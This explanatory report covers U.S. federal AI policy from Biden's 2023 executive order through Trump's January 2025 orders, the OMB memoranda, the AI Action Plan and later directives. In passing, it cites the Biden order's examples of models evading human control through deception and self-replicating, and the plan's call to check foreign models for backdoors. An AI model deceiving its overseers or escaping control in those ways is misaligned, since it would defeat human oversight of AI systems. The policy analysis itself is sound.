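# Executive Order 14179 and the January 2025 revocation of Biden's AI order

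## What did Biden's AI order require of AI developers?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. It made global AI dominance the stated policy of the United States and called for an action plan within 180 days. Three days earlier, on the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.

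An executive order is a written directive from the president, normally addressed to federal officials. *Executive Orders*, an introduction for the Congressional Research Service (Richards, 2021), explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, and that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds. That power must come from Article II of the Constitution or from Congress. A president who wants to bind a private company therefore usually needs a statute that authorizes it. A later president can revoke the order without asking Congress.

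Most of the Biden order concerned the government itself. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, many with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. The actions fall into eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. They range from a Treasury report on cybersecurity in banks to easier visas for AI specialists. Only a small part of the order applied directly to AI developers, nearly all of it in section 4.2.

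### The reporting requirement

In section 4.2(a), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order's text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines this as a model that learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading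 human control through deception. The definition covers such models even if their developers add safeguards against misuse.

Such a company owed the government three kinds of information, on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training activities, with the physical and digital protections around the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters, which anyone who copies them can run), and how the company guarded them;
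- how the model performed in red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. On its face, that interim wording did not require companies to run any such tests.

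The order also required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not the owner trained models on it.

The definition's danger test is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order also set numerical thresholds. The Commerce Department was to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA or proteins) with more than 10^23. It also covered any computing cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. *The AI Executive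 Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold.

The general threshold and the cluster threshold fit together. At full capacity the smallest reportable cluster needs

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. In other words, a cluster was reportable if it could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

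Morrison Foerster estimated such a cluster at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That figure uses the chip's peak speed with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The Commerce Department later proposed measuring speed without sparsity, which raises the number to about 100,000.

### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Sections 4.2(c) to (e) addressed foreign actors' ability to rent large clusters from American cloud companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person using their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and give the provider the same information.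 Under the interim test, a model counted if it met both general thresholds, requiring more than 10^26 operations and training on a cluster of the size described above.

These provisions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency, and on an emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The reporting requirement for developers rested on a different law, the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industrial capacity for national defence, so an argument against one legal basis did not necessarily apply to the other.

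Neither set of provisions let the government block a model's release. Section 4.2 did not require a licence, approval before release or compliance with a safety standard. A company whose tests found an alarming capability had to report the result and any measures it had taken, but Section 4.2 did not stop it from then releasing the model.

### What companies reported

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and defence-industry surveys, began with a one-off, mandatory survey. It sent this on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In late October, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had reported their red-team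 test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. The department did not say how many companies had answered or what the tests had found.

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, so in September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS by email if it had a training run above 10^26 operations or a qualifying cluster, or planned one within the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any follow-up. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The proposal raised the networking speed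 threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The rule had not been finalized when Trump revoked the order.

Commerce also set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI), later renamed, inside NIST to develop tests for advanced models. During 2024 AISI signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by October it had completed its first pre-release test of a new model. The agreements were voluntary, unlike the requirements in section 4.2, but they let government staff examine a model themselves, which that section did not provide for.

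### Did any model cross the threshold?

Biden's officials intended the general threshold to cover future models. One of them said, in a press account cited by Morrison Foerster, that existing models would fall below it but the next generation probably would not. That prediction was roughly right. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok-3. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

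The training came earlier, though. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, reports that Musk announced in the first days of January 2025 that the main phase of training was complete and had used ten times the computing power of Grok-2. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10^25 operations, so Musk's multiple gives about 3 × 10^26 for Grok-3. Epoch's own estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^26. By either figure, the run had passed the threshold while the Biden order was still in force. The cluster, with around 100,000 H100 chips, was almost exactly at the hardware threshold. BIS treats survey answers as confidential, and no public record shows whether xAI reported the run.

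Among models that were public by the end of 2024, the largest estimate in Epoch's list is 5.0 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These figures are rough. When developers disclose little, Epoch infers training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch gives no estimate for a few models, such as OpenAI's o1. It is therefore unlikely, but possible, that a model released by then crossed the threshold.

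The requirement had an effect before Grok-3. It also covered planned training, so companies filed reports in 2024, when virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold. The threshold for biological models was much lower. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes an American protein model, announced in 2024, that took over 10^24 operations to train, ten times that threshold. A Chinese protein model had already exceeded it sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

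The same analysis found a loophole in the lower limit, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general language model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as a small share of its training data, and its developer would not have to report it.

### The objections

Critics first attacked the order's legal basis. Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War to let the president steer industry towards defence needs, and its best-known powers allow the government to have its orders filled first or pay for new factories. The Biden order relied on a less well-known part, section 705, which lets the president demand information and records from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George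 Mason University, argues that this discretion is limited to the Act's purposes, and that those purposes concern supply. Presidents have used the DPA for minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI models were not in short supply, and the order's concerns with discrimination, labelling and lost jobs had little to do with defence. Mehra adds that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

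Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, had already answered much of this. Section 705 is broadly worded and does not limit the government to one-off surveys, although BIS had mostly used it for those, including one of the AI industry in 1994. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, adding energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well beyond arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS argued more specifically in its proposed rule that makers of military equipment and security software would come to build on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure.

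Bullock has the stronger argument on the text of the statute. The passages Mehra quotes about labelling and social harms come from the order's opening statements of purpose, while the list in section 4.2(a) covers weapons, software exploits, self-replication and the theft of weights. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably uphold a similar disclosure rule framed around foreign threats, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The point about novelty is harder to dismiss, because a permanent reporting system for one industry, with questions that BIS could extend at will, was a new use of section 705, and no court ruled on it before the revocation.

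Another complaint was about using training compute as the threshold for reporting. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models. Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models just below the threshold. Epoch AI defends training compute as a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score better on capability tests. But it also projects that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would cover around 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The order addressed this by requiring continued updates to the reporting conditions. Compute also determined only who had to report, while the evidence about danger was supposed to come from red-team results. This helps answer the complaint that the threshold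 would catch too many harmless models, but it does little about dangerous small models, whose developers would never receive the questions.

Critics also worried about the burden on innovation. Mehra expected detailed disclosures to require specialist staff and delay products, which would help Chinese competitors, but conceded that no cost figures were available. Omaar worried about open-source projects. BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, a trivial amount for firms able to fill a data centre with 100,000 chips. The companies' own comments on the proposed rule, as Bullock summarises them, support this view. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted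 standardised questions and limits on how the government could use the answers.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, calling it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump made the same promise as a candidate, the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW reported days after the election. In January 2025, Mehra still thought it unclear whether Trump would repeal all or only part of the order, and whether he would make it a priority.

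## What did the two orders of January 2025 do in law?

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded 78 of Biden's directives (67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda). The published text, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists the AI order as item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank.

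Trump justified the list as a whole by objecting to diversity programmes, "open borders" and climate policy, which he blamed for inflation and for overburdening businesses. None of these reasons concerned AI, which appears only in the title of item (ggg). He had no legal duty to say more. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how federal agencies make rules and lets courts review what they do, but Richards notes that the Supreme Court has held that the APA does not allow direct review of the president's own actions.

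The list did not cover all of Biden's AI policy. Trump left out Executive Order 14141, on building AI infrastructure, which Biden had signed six days earlier. That order remained in force until 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

In section 3(b), Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House coordinating bodies, to review what the government had already done under the 78 directives and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate. They also had 45 days, until 6 March, to list further Biden directives for revocation. Section 3(c) gave the national security adviser the same 45 days to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend which ones to rescind. These included an October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which Biden had issued because his AI order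 called for it. It was a separate directive and not one of the 78, so it stayed in force during the review.

Because EO 14110 had drawn on emergency powers, Trump also had to notify Congress that the rescission order had revoked it. He did so on 17 March in a letter to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He wrote that EO 14110 had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and that this emergency "remains in effect". Biden's instructions about the foreign customers of American cloud companies had therefore lapsed, but Trump or a later president could issue similar ones without declaring a new emergency.

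### Executive Order 14179, section by section

The order of 23 January is the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has six sections and fills two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for the Biden order.

In Section 1, which states the order's purpose, Trump credits America's lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and writes that keeping that lead requires AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He does not define either phrase, and nothing later in the order requires developers to build such systems.

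Section 2, a single sentence, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The rest of the order uses this policy as the test for what to keep and what to discard.

Section 3 takes its definition of AI from a federal statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. Under Biden, BIS had used the same definition in its 2024 proposed rule.

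Section 4 orders the action plan. Trump gave the job to the holders of three posts:

- Michael Kratsios, assistant to the president for science and technology;
- David Sacks, special advisor for AI and crypto;
- Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, whom Secretary of State Marco Rubio replaced in May 2025.

They were to work with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and any agency heads that Kratsios and Waltz considered relevant. The 180-day deadline, counted from the signing, fell on 22 July 2025.

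Section 5(a) required the same three officials to review "immediately" all policies, regulations and other actions taken by agencies under the Biden order, and to identify any that "are or may be" inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that would take time, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

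This review overlapped with the one in the rescission order, but Trump had assigned that one to different officials and given them no test beyond what was "appropriate". The new test was broad, and a measure could fail it merely because it might be inconsistent with a one-sentence policy. But Trump set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results.

Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise, rather than repeal, two memoranda: M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. OMB could rewrite the memoranda, as it did that April, but an executive order could not remove its legal duty to have policies on both subjects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a 2020 law requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, including on how to reduce discriminatory effects. Another law,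 passed as part of the defence act for 2023, requires it to ensure that federal AI contracts protect privacy and civil rights.

Under the standard provisions in Section 6, EO 14179 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and officials must carry it out within existing law and budgets. The order places no duties on private companies.

### From leadership to dominance

Trump had set a national AI policy once before, in Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). That order's policy was to "sustain and enhance" the United States' "scientific, technological, and economic leadership position" in AI research and deployment. Executive Order 14179 uses the same two verbs but changes their object to "global AI dominance". Neither order defines its term, but "dominance" implies a larger gap than "leadership",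 since a country can lead a field in which others are close behind.

The 2019 sentence also called for a coordinated federal strategy to reach its goal, guided by five principles: pursue technical breakthroughs; develop technical standards and lower the barriers to safe testing and deployment; train workers; foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy; and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from rivals. EO 14179 has no such list. Except where it cites the title of the Biden order, it does not mention safety, trust, privacy, civil liberties or allies.

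That silence has limited significance, because the 2019 order was a seven-page programme for research budgets, government data, standards and training, while EO 14179 left nearly all substance to a plan that did not exist yet. Trump had already told OMB in 2019 to look for ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI, but in the same clause he had told it to protect civil liberties and privacy. His 2025 instruction about barriers omitted that qualification.

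### Which order revoked the Biden order?

Many accounts wrongly credit EO 14179 with revoking EO 14110. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, for example, lists EO 14110 as revoked by EO 14179 on 23 January 2025. Trump made the same mistake in December 2025, when he wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that, pursuant to EO 14179, he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

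Executive Order 14179 did not itself revoke Executive Order 14110. It can be misread as doing so because Trump writes in section 1 that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But that is a statement of purpose that names no policy, and no later section revokes one. Section 5, headed "Implementation of Order Revocation", refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which makes sense only if the revocation had already happened. For the revocation, Trump's letter to the House names the rescission order, and the notes to the U.S. Code cite section 2(ggg) of that order.

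Trump offered no rationale about AI when he revoked the Biden order, three days before he signed EO 14179. Anyone who treats EO 14179 as the revocation will therefore link the revocation to a rationale about innovation that came later.

### What revocation left in place

When a president revokes an order, the instruction to agencies ends, but what they produced while following it is not automatically undone, because agencies usually act under powers that Congress has given them. The effect on each measure depends on what kind of measure it is.

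A final regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), the APA counts repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency must generally publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and then wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version. In July 2018, Trump directly rewrote three provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations by executive order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) calls somewhat unusual, but he did not try this with Biden's AI measures.

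Unfinished rules are much easier to stop. A new administration can decline to issue them, and recent presidents who took over from the other party have begun by freezing rules in progress. Guidance is also easy to remove, since an agency can usually withdraw it without asking for comments, but the agency still has to act. For example, the health department released its strategic plan for AI under the Biden order on 10 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. The order was revoked ten days later, but the revocation did not withdraw the plan or include instructions for what the department should do with it.

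Contracts are the slowest to change. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025), a law firm's client alert of 29 January, addressed contractors' questions about what happens to a contract clause when the order behind it is revoked. The government's procurement regulation normally changes through notice and comment, and the changes usually apply only to contracts signed afterwards. The firm advised clients to ask their contracting officers. It warned that the effect of the revocations would remain unclear until agencies acted, and that agencies had sometimes taken months or years to put an executive order into effect.

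The January orders also left the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic formally unchanged, since neither order mentions the agreements or the institute.

### The end of the reporting requirement

The reporting requirement had no such protection. BIS had not finished its permanent rule, so the requirement rested on Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department. When Trump withdrew that instruction, no regulation was in place to continue the requirement. The Congressional Research Service states that the requirements for both models and computing clusters are "no longer in force".

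If BIS had finalized its rule before the inauguration, the new administration would have had to remove it through another rulemaking or persuade Congress to overturn it. In the meantime, companies above the thresholds would still have had to file quarterly notices, unless BIS found a way to exempt them.

The revocation did not end the Commerce Department's power to require information from AI companies. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department holds that power under the Defense Production Act (DPA) through Executive Order 13603, from 2012, which was not among the 78 that Trump revoked. His Commerce Department could therefore have sent AI companies another compulsory survey without a new order from him. The DPA itself protects the confidentiality of the answers companies had already given, so the revocation did not open them to the public.

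There is no known record that BIS formally withdrew the proposed rule. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, still lists the Federal Register proposal as not yet enacted, although its copy dates from November 2024. By contrast, AGORA labels its entry for an export rule on AI chips, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), "now defunct".

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda in *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* (September 2025) and *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (July 2026). Neither digest lists the rule as pending or withdrawn, but the firm covers only rules that affect international trade, so it might have left this one out anyway.

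The proposed rule is effectively dead, and it binds nobody even if BIS never withdraws it. To revive it, BIS would at least have to revise the draft's statement of legal authority, which cites the revoked EO 14110 alongside the DPA and EO 13603. It would also have to explain how compulsory reporting fits a policy of removing barriers.

### The two presidents' orders compared

| | The Biden order (EO 14110) | Trump's orders (EO 14148 and EO 14179) |
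|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | "Global AI dominance" |
| Duties on developers | Report very large models, their security and their test results; report large computing clusters | None |
| Legal basis | General presidential authority, plus the DPA for developers' reports and emergency economic powers for the cloud provisions | General presidential authority; no specific statute cited |
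| Testing | NIST to write guidance on red-team testing; companies to report results | No provision |
| Federal use of AI | OMB guidance, with attention to risks to rights and safety | OMB to revise that guidance within 60 days |

### Supporters and critics

In EO 14179, issued in January, Trump argued that Biden's policies stood in the way of innovation, but he did not identify which policies he meant. Vice President JD Vance continued the argument in Paris on 11 February, when he promised that the action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

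The main groups outside government had already stated their positions on the reporting requirement in October 2024, when BIS took comments on its proposed rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, argued that BIS had not justified quarterly reports, worried about the burden, and recommended annual reports instead. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. He wanted quarterly reports to cover more, so that the government would get a more accurate picture of companies' red-teaming and safety practices. He also asked for a confidential channel for employees to report concerns and a registry of large concentrations of chips.

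Trump's revocation thus went further than the Chamber's comments, which had asked for three fewer reports a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had not opposed mandatory reporting either. For those who shared Chaudhry's view, more was lost than the rule itself, because neither January order gave the government another way to get the same information.

That June, the Congressional Research Service summarised similar arguments in the wider debate. Opponents of new AI regulation argued that existing laws could handle the risks, that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and that the United States might lose its lead to China. Supporters answered that some systems may behave dangerously or unpredictably, and that clear rules give developers legal certainty and increase public trust in AI.

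The argument about small companies has little force against this requirement, because BIS had found that every company above its thresholds was a well-resourced technology firm. The argument about China is harder to judge because it depends on whether the reports slowed anyone down. The case for keeping the reports depends on whether they ever alerted the government to a danger. The answers that could settle either question are in BIS's confidential files.

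## How were the action plan and the review of Biden-era measures carried out?

Trump's officials produced both documents that EO 14179 required, close to their deadlines. The order also required a review of everything agencies had done under the Biden order. The reviewers are not known to have published any findings, so the only way to see the results is to trace each measure individually.

| Instruction in EO 14179 | Due | Result |
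|---|---|---|
| Revise OMB memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | 24 March 2025 | M-25-21 and M-25-22, both dated 3 April 2025 |
| Submit an AI action plan to the president | 22 July 2025 | Plan published on 23 July 2025 |
| Review agency actions taken under the Biden order | "Immediately", with no end date | No known published findings |

The memoranda were ten days late. The plan may have been on time, because the order set a deadline for submitting it to the president and did not mention publication.

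### New rules for the government's own AI

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, signed both new memoranda. The first, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), replaced M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, which set the Biden administration's rules for agencies that use AI.

Much of the Biden-era structure survived. Every agency still needs a chief AI officer, and most must still publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. At least 57 agencies had appointed such officers by July 2024, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings. But a White House fact sheet of 7 April, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who no longer oversee "layers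 of bureaucracy".

Both memoranda also set minimum practices for risky uses. Biden's OMB had sorted these into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, and Vought merged the two into "high-impact" AI. The main test is still whether the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. Diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who keeps a federal benefit are presumed to qualify. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

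| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups and mitigate them; stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination cannot be adequately mitigated | Describe data on protected groups and any planned mitigation in the impact assessment; monitor for breaches of civil rights law |
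| Telling people about an adverse AI decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable | For pilot programmes only, when possible |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities, including underserved ones | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
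| Deadline for compliance | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

M-24-10 had nine minimum practices for all risky systems and six more for those affecting rights, while M-25-21 has seven in total. Some of the difference is consolidation, such as making independent review part of the impact assessment instead of a separate step. But Vought also removed several protections for the people on whom agencies use AI. Someone who loses a benefit may still be able to appeal to a human, but the minimum practices no longer require the agency to tell that person AI was involved, and people who don't know this have less reason to appeal.

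He also exempted pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. As before, a practice can be waived only if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". M-24-10 already required a public summary of each waiver, although Brookings counts public disclosure as an addition.

The new deadline was 16 months later than the old one, which had passed seven weeks before Trump took office. Anex-Ries, an outside expert quoted by FedScoop, a government technology news site, thought the written guidance kept the core requirements but said it "remains to be seen how faithfully this guidance will be implemented".

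The second memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memorandum on how agencies buy AI. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) summarised the aims of M-24-18 as managing risk and performance, promoting a competitive market, and organising the work of buying AI. Vought's three themes in M-25-22 are nearly the same, except that the competitive market is now an "American" one and agencies are to buy American AI where the law allows.

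Vought's rules require contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. In M-24-10, OMB had only advised agencies to consider such a clause. The new rules cover contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews or extends them after that date. The rules bind agencies, but Brookings points out that they bind a vendor only once they appear in its contract or in procurement regulations.

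### The AI Action Plan

The White House asked for public comments on the plan in February 2025. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes extensive comment from academia, civil society and industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, asked the government in its *FMF Response* to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security, and above all in better ways to measure what advanced models can do.

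The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, was concerned instead about theft and sabotage by foreign states. It argued that a developer that spent enough to keep out state-backed hackers might fall behind its rivals, and that security was therefore a market failure for the government to fix.

The resulting plan, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), carries the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio. It is 28 pages long and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It recommends more than 90 actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The recommendations are for federal agencies, and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) calls the goals nonbinding.

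The three officials wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". They were objecting mainly to rules that might have followed, not to the reports companies were already filing. Elsewhere they called Biden's actions "dangerous" but named none besides the order.

Six months after Trump ordered an immediate review, the officials recommended a wider search for barriers to AI than the one in EO 14179, which had covered only measures taken under the Biden order. They wanted the White House science office to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI, and OMB to work with every agency to find and repeal the unnecessary ones. They also wanted a review of all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case any rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Finally, they recommended that agencies consider a state's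 AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and limit the money if those laws might make it less effective.

The plan also recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It does not call for a different method of managing risk. NIST had published the framework in January 2023, nine months before the Biden order, so this change too went beyond the review that Trump had ordered.

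In a related recommendation, the plan applied Trump's objection to "ideological bias" in EO 14179 to federal purchasing. Agencies would buy a frontier language model only if its developer made sure that it was objective and showed none of what the officials called "top-down ideological bias".

### What the plan kept on frontier risks

The plan is closer to the Biden order on the dangers of the most capable models than its language on regulation suggests. The three officials warned that such models may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had included most of the same risks. The definition's third example, a model that evades human control, has no direct counterpart in the officials' list.

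According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and the model is difficult to use where lives are at stake. The plan therefore recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate attacks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it.

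The plan also recommends that the defence and homeland security departments help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, which partly addresses the worry about underinvestment. Federal plans for responding to cyber incidents would cover failures of AI systems. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the parts on incident response and secure military AI.

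The plan places no reporting duty on AI developers. It does recommend requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms rather than relying on "voluntary attestation". But for frontier models, it recommends evaluations "in partnership with" the developers.

### From safety institute to standards center

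The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was to lead those evaluations. It had been called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, and it remained part of NIST.

AISI's main task stayed much the same after it was renamed CAISI. In October 2024, Biden's national security memorandum had told the Commerce Department, working through AISI, to build a lasting capability to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing" of frontier models, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The action plan also has CAISI lead voluntary evaluations of frontier models, but describes them in terms of national security.

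The plan also told CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, and to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers. CAISI was to convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share evaluation methods.

The plan was nonbinding, so it could not guarantee the money or authority for these measures. That November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was still urging the government to fund CAISI sufficiently and make it the lead agency on AI risks. CNAS also wanted officials to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

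### Two directives that outlived the first week

Trump revoked EO 14141, Biden's order on AI infrastructure, on the day the action plan came out. He did so through section 4 of Executive Order 14318, on permits for data centres, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the U.S. Code. Both presidents wanted more AI infrastructure built in the United States, and the plan devotes its second pillar to that goal. Trump kept Biden's order for six months and revoked it when he had a replacement.

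The October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSM-25, stayed in force for 15 months after the deadline for reviewing Biden's security memoranda, until Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the new memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. He gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

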